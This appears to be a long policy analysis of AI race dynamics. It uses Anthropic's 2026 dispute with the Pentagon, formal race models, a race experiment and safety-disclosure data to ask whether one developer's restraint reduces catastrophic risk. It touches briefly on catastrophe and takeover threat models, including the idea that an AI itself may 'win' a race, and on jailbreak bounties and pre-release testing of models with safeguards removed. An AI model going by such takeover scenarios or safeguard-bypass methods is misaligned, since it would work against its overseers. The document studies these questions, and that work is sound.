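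Grace also criticises a habit of treating any pressure as irresistible. People conclude that if nobody can stop AI forever, delaying it is worthless, though a five-year delay would give safety researchers five more years. Step 1 therefore combines the claim that somebody will eventually build powerful AI with the claim that somebody will build it just as soon, and just as carelessly, whatever a particular company does. The first claim is likely true, but the argument needs something close to the second.

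If a cautious developer makes AI arrive sooner, it helps create the race it cites as its reason for taking part. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, writing that it must try hard not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. Withholding research keeps rivals from learning the method, but they can still see from a strong new model what is possible, which gives them a reason to hurry.

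Anthropic may similarly have helped to create the military demand that its rivals met. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to Amodei, and officials came to depend on them. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised that they relied on one software provider "without another alternative". They then looked for alternatives on looser terms. The Pentagon would probably have adopted frontier models anyway, since it made awards to four developers in July 2025, but perhaps later.

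Most of Grace's examples involve regulators or widely shared norms, which is the main weakness of the case when applied to a single company. The examples show that societies can slow a technology down, but not that one firm can do so by abstaining. Grace's proposals are also mostly for many people to act on, including funders, legislators and researchers. Grace wrote weeks after ChatGPT's release, before most of today's investment in AI. Grace claimed no strong view on whether people should slow AI down, only that the first guess should be "probably".

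Even if one company's abstention changes little, joining the race helps only if the careful developer can make its AI safe after winning. Grace calls victory futile otherwise, and adds in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that the ultimate winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. In simple race models, speeding up is also not always the best response to a rival. Step 4 is therefore most convincing for people who think safety is difficult but achievable. If safety is easy, it matters less who leads, and if it is impossible, a careful leader cannot help by building the same AI first.

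### Would a developer use its influence?

Andy Matuschak, a software designer, criticised Anthropic's *Core views* for omitting incentives. An AI company and its founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from moving faster. Anthropic did not explain why it would resist these incentives, or why other laboratories would take notice of its safety work.

In a negotiation, a supplier can insist on a limit only if the customer fears losing the supplier. A supplier that believes it must never give up its place can therefore offer advice but not demand anything. Even real leverage may be short-lived. Anthropic had the most leverage when it had the only frontier model on classified systems, which was also why the Pentagon wanted to replace it.

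A supplier can also exert influence without threatening to leave. Its engineers can choose default settings, warn officers where a model is unreliable and help design tests. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause, which is probably the best public example from 2026 of a supplier using its position, though Anthropic's willingness to walk away may have helped. If so, the two strategies partly complement each other, because a company that stays can bargain harder when another has left.

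### Does complicity matter if someone else would do it?

Even if the influence argument is right about the consequences, a company may still have reason not to do something wrong itself. Most people would think a skilled locksmith should refuse to help burglars enter a house, even if a clumsier locksmith might then break the door. The commenter kouteiheika puts this objection more bluntly, asking sarcastically what could be safer than helping the Pentagon and Palantir kill people. kouteiheika also fears that the rich and powerful will monopolise AI, so it is little comfort that one of the companies in charge is more careful than the rest.

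The usual argument against restraint is that a company can avoid taking part in harm and still leave other people worse off. If it refuses to let its model choose targets and the military uses a worse one instead, more civilians may die. This argument is stronger against Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons than against its red line on mass domestic surveillance. Amodei called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", so on that view Anthropic would be taking part in a wrong even if its model worked perfectly. His main objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are unreliable and could endanger soldiers and civilians, and anyone who refuses for that reason has to consider whether a replacement would be more dangerous.

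### When does refusing reduce harm?

Suppose a disputed use causes harm *H* if the restrained developer supplies it and harm *R* if a rival does, and let *p* be the chance that a rival steps in after a refusal. If nobody steps in, the use does not happen and there is no harm, so the expected harm after a refusal is *p* × *R*. Refusal reduces expected harm only if *p* × *R* is less than *H*.

Suppose the expected harm is 10 if a cautious developer supplies the model (*H*) and 15 if a rival does (*R*), because the rival's model makes more mistakes or has weaker filters. If the rival has a 0.9 chance of replacing a developer that refuses, refusal leads to an expected harm of 13.5, which is worse than 10. If the chance is 0.5, the expected harm falls to 7.5, which is better than 10. Refusal reduces expected harm only when the chance of replacement is below two in three, which is *H* divided by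 *R*.

In this calculation, refusal cannot backfire if the rival would do no more harm than the restrained developer, even if substitution is certain. People who defend a sale by saying "someone else would do it" therefore also need to show that the other supplier would do it worse. Contract terms affect how much the two suppliers differ. If both let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, and neither can monitor or block a request, their different attitudes to safety have little effect on what happens, so *H* and *R* move closer together and only differences in the models themselves remain. A permissive developer that keeps a working safety stack has a better claim to be reducing harm than one that gives up its safeguards.

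Delay can make refusal worthwhile even when substitution is likely. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over two years and a rival needs seven months to take over. At a 0.9 chance of substitution, the delay lowers the expected harm from refusing from 13.5 to about 9.6, slightly below the 10 from supplying. If the harm built up over ten years instead, the same delay would lower it only to about 12.7. Delay is worth more if people use the time, for instance if Congress passes a law or developers make their models more reliable.

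A refusal also sets a precedent. It may encourage other suppliers to keep their limits, or draw public attention to a use that few people knew about. But if the customer punishes the refusal, other suppliers may become more compliant. The first two effects reduce the expected harm, and the third increases it.

| Situation (*H* = 10, *R* = 15) | Expected harm after refusal | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|
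| Substitution chance 0.9 | 13.5 | Backfires |
| Substitution chance 0.5 | 7.5 | Helps |
| Chance 0.9, with a seven-month delay in two years | 9.6 | Helps slightly |
| Chance 0.9, with a precedent that prevents 4 units of harm elsewhere | 9.5 | Helps slightly |
| Chance 0.5, with a precedent that causes 3 units of harm elsewhere | 10.5 | Backfires slightly |

Nobody can measure these quantities for classified work, and the calculation leaves out complicity. Still, it shows that the most important facts would be how likely substitution is, how long it takes, and whether the replacement is worse.

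### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026, the Pentagon could not replace it immediately. Gemini and ChatGPT were available on unclassified systems, but officials were still discussing classified access, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. The military kept using Claude. McNamee reported that defense contractors were dropping the model, but that two sources had told The Washington Post the military would use it in the Iran campaign until a replacement was ready. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

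Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September. He said all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago", and he expected to finish the rest by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Jeong (2026), summarising the BBC's report for the South Korean site iNews24, wrote that the Pentagon had missed its original target of late August because so many systems contained Claude.

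The Pentagon had therefore replaced Claude in a little over seven months. For general classified work, the chance of substitution turned out to be close to 1. But *p* in the calculation refers to the two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and outsiders do not know whether the Pentagon has used any company's model for either. OpenAI's contract prohibits at least some of that surveillance. Anthropic's rivals probably took over mostly work that Anthropic had been willing to do, such as intelligence analysis and planning. Claude continued to do that work until the replacements were ready, so the delay did not prevent it.

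By refusing two uses, Anthropic lost its say over all the others, including target selection on Maven. If the new suppliers are less careful, any additional harm from those uses counts against the refusal under the influence argument. But OpenAI may be the safer supplier for this work if, as it says, it can check how the military uses its models, which Anthropic could not do. xAI has published too little for the same comparison.

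Officials disagree about whether the replacements are as good. Michael said the transition had "been great" and that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Users may well have said such things, but his account is weak evidence because he negotiated against Anthropic and cited no test results.

Another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's software. GenAI.mil did not let users build agents, connect a model to their inboxes or reach it through an API, which lets other programs use the model. Claude might have been just as slow under those restrictions, so the comparison is not strong evidence for Claude. A third official told staff not to bring in any work they had not run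 through AI at least once.

The Pentagon's unclassified platform also grew quickly without Claude (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That growth is weak evidence of how well the other models perform difficult classified tasks.

Michael wants the Pentagon to use several models because the leading developer changes so often. If the department keeps several suppliers on its classified networks, it can also replace the next refusing developer much more quickly. That would raise *p* and shorten the delay.

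### What Anthropic kept

According to step 3, Anthropic should have lost its place at the front. That seemed possible in early March, when The Jerusalem Post reported that its investors were "racing to contain the damage". But in November Anthropic still had its technical lead. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

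Anthropic's revenue also grew, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). The disputed military contract was worth up to $200 million (Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026), or about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue.

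Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It might have earned more without the dispute, but growth elsewhere more than offset any lost income. An injunction had also suspended most of the government's measures since late March, so these results show how Anthropic did after refusing and then getting substantial court protection, which is easier than refusing without it.

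Anthropic's political standing is harder to judge. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day, Michael replied publicly that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Both statements came after the August ruling for Anthropic (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*) and before the September ruling against it, which Defense News reported.

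Lutnick also said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." This suggests that Anthropic regained some trust by giving way on something, so the case is not clear evidence that a company can refuse the government and keep its influence. Anthropic had also changed its approach. Curi reported that personality differences under Amodei had made the conflict worse, and that the company was giving Tom Brown, another co-founder, a larger role in its relations with the White House.

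Outside the Pentagon, Anthropic still has a voice in policy, though that may not be enough to get a law passed. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call in September for slower AI development. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the legislation that Amodei proposed in November as "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

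Developers race for customers, technical leadership and influence on government. Anthropic lost a customer, kept its technical lead and lost some of its influence. It can still argue about national AI policy, but it has much less say in how the armed forces use AI from day to day, which is the influence that accepting military work was supposed to protect. That loss may grow over the years as officers get used to other companies' models and write their procedures around them.

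Anthropic may also have been able to refuse because it was already strong, so its later success is weak evidence of how refusing would affect a developer with a weaker model or one that depended on government contracts. No frontier developer in either position has publicly refused the any-lawful-use clause.

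## What do race models and experiments say about one developer's restraint?

Anthropic's case alone cannot show what restraint usually achieves, but formal models offer further evidence. A researcher specifies what competing developers want and what each can do, then works out how they would behave. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, but anyone can change an assumption and see whether the result still holds. Nearly all of these models are about developers that move more slowly or take more precautions than they have to, rather than companies that refuse to sell their AI for a particular use.

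### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, still cited model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

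Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") measures how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *d* and the enmity between the teams is *e*. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower accepts defeat, the follower's expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. It stays behind as long as *s* − *d* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e* without being overtaken, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the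 enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader cares about disaster just as much in the second case, but its rival will take bigger risks to win.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a leader that insists on more safety than *d*/*e*, but their assumptions imply what would happen. Suppose the lead *d* is 0.2, enmity *e* is 0.5 and the leader insists on a safety level of 0.8. Overtaking with a safety level just under 0.6 is then worth almost 0.6 to the follower, while staying behind is worth 0.4, so the follower overtakes. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 40% because the follower can win without cutting its precautions as far.

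A third team can reverse this result. If the leader withdraws and the second team is only 0.05 ahead of the third, the second team can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. In this model, the leader's restraint lowers the risk if the teams behind it are far apart and raises it if they are close together. The AI industry of 2026 looks more like the close race, with several companies near the frontier.

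More teams usually make the race more dangerous in this model. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five, assuming maximum enmity and capabilities that vary as widely as safety levels can. If all capabilities are public, the figures are 67% and 83%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

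The figures also show that ignorance is safer than full knowledge, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions. Later work complicates both findings. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu) finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in races where a small advantage is nearly enough to win. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose activity may cross an unknown threshold and endanger everyone. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what kind of danger they share.

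### Why developers race in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of one developer's restraint with those of a common rule. It models three identical developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

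Cutting a developer's research share lengthens its takeoff, but less than proportionally. Halving the share from 50% to 25% extends the takeoff from 18 months to 22.1, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

The danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are advancing, and safety knowledge reduces the danger from each. A slower developer has learned more by the time it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer at that level. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month", *V*. Cumulative hazard is a running total of danger, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe.

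Suppose one of *N* developers considers delaying by a month. It is responsible for one *N*th of the industry's danger, so its delay removes *V*/*N*. All *N* developers benefit, since a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy what they all have at stake, but the developer that delays counts only its own benefit. With three developers, it ignores two-thirds of the good its delay does, and likewise two-thirds of the harm it does by speeding up.

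Delay also has two costs. The developer receives its rewards later, which costs *r* per month. It also becomes less likely to win a commercial prize for leading the industry, which makes up a share π of everything the developers have at stake. The strength of this contest, κ, determines how much a head start improves a developer's odds. The loss of odds costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* per month, so a racing developer accepts the delay only if

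*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or equivalently *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A common rule delays all developers together. One of them still wins the prize, and no one's odds of winning it change, so the developers as a group should accept the delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan uses three developers, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a racing developer will wait a month only if the delay removes at least about 8.3% of the hazard, while the group as a whole would wait for a reduction of just 0.25%. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3%. At this value of κ, a developer one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are tied.

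In the model, developers who race put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that is best for them as a group, they nearly stop capability research, giving it 0.06% of their computing power. They then finish in 69 months, and the risk falls to 5.8%. A milder rule that can delay them by at most 12 months leaves the risk at 47%.

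Extra safety research helps much less if developers keep racing. In Gan's model, making every developer give 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the racing risk from 75% to 53.6%. Developers respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk falls to 4.1%.

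### What happens when one developer slows down

Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The table's final column follows from Gan's formulas for arrival dates and the prize.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer is restrained | Risk if all keep to that share | Restrained developer's chance of the prize |
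|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | about 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | about 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | about 1% |

One developer's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if every developer kept it. That still matters, because cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 75% to 57% is a large reduction. But a developer that nearly stops finishes about four years after its rivals and gives up almost any chance of winning the race.

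The rivals' response contributes little to the fall in risk. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger had almost gone. Their slowing accounts for only the last four percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore depends on assuming that the restrained developer would have caused a third of the danger.

Rivals may also respond by speeding up. When one developer makes a small cut, the others slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's baseline the prize is exactly three times that value, which is the threshold for three developers, so a small cut produces no response. With four developers the threshold is eight times, and the same prize would make rivals speed up. Anyone who expects restraint to start a general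 slowdown must therefore assume few developers or a very large prize.

Gan finds one arrangement that removes the incentive to race without directly limiting speed. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The arrangement would not work if only one developer published, because the others would gain its findings and keep their own secret.

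The model also suggests that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, would do little to slow the race. The accord leaves developers free to choose their speed, so each still gains as much from going faster. It could still lower the risk by improving safety work, but developers would offset part of that reduction by speeding up. For example, if safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once developers sped up. Gan does not estimate how well the accord's audits would work.

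### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Gan's model therefore calculates how much developers would have to care about the prize to race that fast, but doesn't predict that they will.

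The results also depend on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, removing 21 percentage points of risk rather than 69. The contest also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule, 44% rather than 65%. Each share is the average of two estimates, one that removes the contest before making developers count all the danger they add and one that removes it after.

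The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because no contest of any strength then makes a 50% research share a stable choice. With the baseline contest and a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months, developers still race, choosing the maximum research share of 95%. When the risk is very low, they choose more than 50% even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, which are below the risk threshold of about 11.8%, though those estimates also cover futures in which development is slower.

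Gan's conclusion depends on people learning to make AI safer during the delay. If developers learned nothing from safety research, an extra month would only expose them to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them down. People who doubt that safety research is making progress therefore have a good reason to reject the conclusion, whatever they think about competition.

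### Can danger stop a race?

Developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*. The firms' top speed is 1, which is faster than *g*. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances.

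In the simplest case, the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they face no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β and they face the risk λ. Racing pays better when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). In that case the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either can do better by racing forever.

A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. If the firm slows to the safe speed for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the risk λ. Slowing is worthwhile when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, so perpetual racing is no longer stable above that cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what the firms expect of each other. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, firms always race when λ is below 0.5, can settle into either pattern when it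 is between 0.5 and 1, and do not race forever when it is above 1.

The middle range is the most relevant to a restrained developer. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival responds by keeping to the safe pace, both are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the firm that slowed gets a payoff of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of about 1.5%. The loss is small, but a firm that is sure its rival will never slow has no reason to accept it, because restraint can end this race only if the rival is willing to slow down too.

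Fudenberg and Koh find that even when risk is high, the leader may keep racing if AI is already far above the threshold, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A developer that delays restraint for too long may therefore find that restraint is no longer in its interest.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. It argues that because a catastrophe would hit every player, the risk appears in everyone's payoff and cancels out when each decides how early to deploy, so it has no deterrent effect, however large the catastrophe. The results differ because a firm that slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger, whereas waiting doesn't help if a rival is certain to deploy the same dangerous system anyway. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and with several near the frontier, one firm's slowdown would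 do less to slow frontier progress.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that firms may race for a prize with negative expected value. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed, and beyond a critical number the prize's expected value becomes negative. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that firms would continue because each would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

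The same model is more favourable to restraint than Gan's. If one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. Credible commitment is difficult, though, because rivals might not rely on a promise that a company can revise. Anthropic had already weakened its own safety framework in February 2026.

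Policy could also change how far a developer falls behind by being careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of advanced AI, but can make it safer when there are few firms, because they then spend some of the extra on safety. Gan cites other economists who have studied compute prices and safety subsidies. If safety work were cheaper, a careful developer would fall less far behind.

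Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose rivals can see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe pace gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices. If the safe pace is half the racing pace (*g* = 0.5) and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of racing. At moderate levels of risk, firms can't sustain the safe pace if the lag is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies could shorten the lag.

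Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes races more dangerous. The results differ because teams in their older model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risks. Firms in the newer model interact repeatedly, so each can use what it knows about a rival to make its own restraint conditional on the rival's. Developers watch each other over years, which favours the newer model, though the older one may be closer to the truth during a short final sprint.

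### An experiment with a simple race

Players in race models calculate well, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each play a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

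In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves exposed the winner to a setback that would wipe out all earnings from the race. The risk of a setback was the share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers varied only this maximum between groups.

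From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (an effect size of 0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32, which are small to moderate effects. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

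The rules may explain why a ninefold increase in maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. A player who makes it can expect about 99 points, while one who always plays Safe ties and gets 59. The experiment therefore rewarded being slightly less careful than the other company, as many people fear the real race does.

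In the main analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. When a player's own last move was Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Players may have copied each other, but some of the apparent copying probably reflects differences between pairs.

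The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. After both players had chosen Safe, each further step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

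The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their registered predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, with no comparison group that developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize, so the experiment cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices. The setback harmed only the winner, unlike a real catastrophe, which would harm everyone. People playing for £2 may also not behave like executives who answer to boards, engineers and regulators.

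Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies in a mathematical model of their game. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 10% and 60%, the stable strategies started Unsafe. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that players can sustain restraint when the danger is great enough and each responds to the other.

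### Military buyers, differing values and reputation

These models do not include a customer like the Pentagon, which can punish a supplier for refusing its terms. Anthropic's red lines also did not require it to slow its research, so Gan's estimate that one developer achieves about 27% of a common rule's benefit does not measure what Anthropic's refusal achieved.

A powerful buyer could still change the incentives to race. In Gan's model, a developer keeps some value even if a rival wins the prize, and secure government business would be part of that value. If a penalty halved it for one developer, that developer's gain from each month of extra speed, apart from getting paid sooner, would rise from 2.5% to 3.3%, because more of its future would depend on winning. So a government that punishes a careful company could push it to race harder. A buyer could also reward caution by paying for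 tested and reliable models, which would reduce what a developer loses by delaying.

The argument that restraint hands influence to less cautious rivals depends on developers differing in caution. The developers in Gan's model are identical, and the teams in Armstrong's differ in capability but care equally about disaster. A more careful developer would reduce risk less by withdrawing, because it would have caused less of the danger. If a developer responsible for a third of the industry's danger nearly stopped and its rivals carried on at the same speed, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 61%. If it were responsible for only a tenth, the risk would fall to about 71%.

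Polborn's model lets players value the prize differently, but they all end up at the same level of dangerous activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable. If that is right, a careful developer that stays in the race may not make it any safer. But the model gives the careful player no way to help the others, for example with safety research, as Anthropic hopes to do. In Gan's model, developers learn from each other's safety work only if they publish everything, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. A careful developer whose discoveries spread could do more good by staying in the race than these models allow.

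A reputation for care could offset some of the competitive disadvantage of restraint. In Gan's contest, a year's delay cuts a developer's odds against each rival to two-fifths of what they were, so its reputation would have to multiply those odds by about 2.5 to make up for the delay. That is a lot to expect from customers' goodwill alone. A shorter delay would require a much smaller boost, and a good reputation can also attract researchers, who might recover some of the lost time. But restraint can hurt a developer's reputation if customers come to see a careful company as a supplier that might refuse them.

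## Does competition reduce safety investment and testing?

Race models predict that competing developers will put too little into safety, but they rest on assumed figures. Gan, for instance, assumed that each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. Testing the prediction would require data on how many people and how much computing power and money each developer devotes to safety, how long it tests a model before release, what it lets outside testers do, and how much safety research it publishes. It would also require the same data from a time when competition was weaker. Developers disclose very little of this information.

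### What developers disclose

The fullest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also sent the companies a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned it, though some left many questions blank.

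In its questionnaire, the institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and its team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but not their sizes. xAI did not return the questionnaire, and the institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Even full answers would be hard to compare, because an engineer who builds filters might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another.

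None of the index's 37 indicators measures the share of computing power or spending that goes to safety. Companies do announce grants to outsiders. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute set up for independent research. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation promised in March to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. But the foundation also funds work on curing disease, so its promise is a poor guide to what OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

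Rewards for outsiders who find flaws are easier to compare, though the sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, OpenAI offered $25,000 in a biology programme for GPT-5.5, and Google pays up to $20,000. xAI rewards people who find ordinary security flaws, but not those who find problems with its models' behaviour.

Published research is easier to observe than budgets. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with stronger records in research on extreme risks than the other six companies they assessed. Counting papers would still be misleading, because it would favour companies that publish everything and would not show whether anyone used the findings before a release.

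Companies disclose most about outside testing. The table covers the flagship models that the institute assessed in spring 2026.

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Deepest access | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | An unreleased version, with its full reasoning visible | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | A version without safety training or filters, with its reasoning visible | Two to three weeks |
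| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | A version with relevant safety filters off | Two to three weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and five others | A version without safety training or filters | Not disclosed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A developer can have many outside testers without all of them being independent of it. OpenAI said that only three of its outside assessors had no financial ties to it: the two government institutes and METR, a research group that studies dangerous AI abilities. Meta has invested in Scale AI, which tested Muse Spark for it. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payments do not depend on their conclusions, but it writes the public summaries of their findings. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish what they learned before a release.

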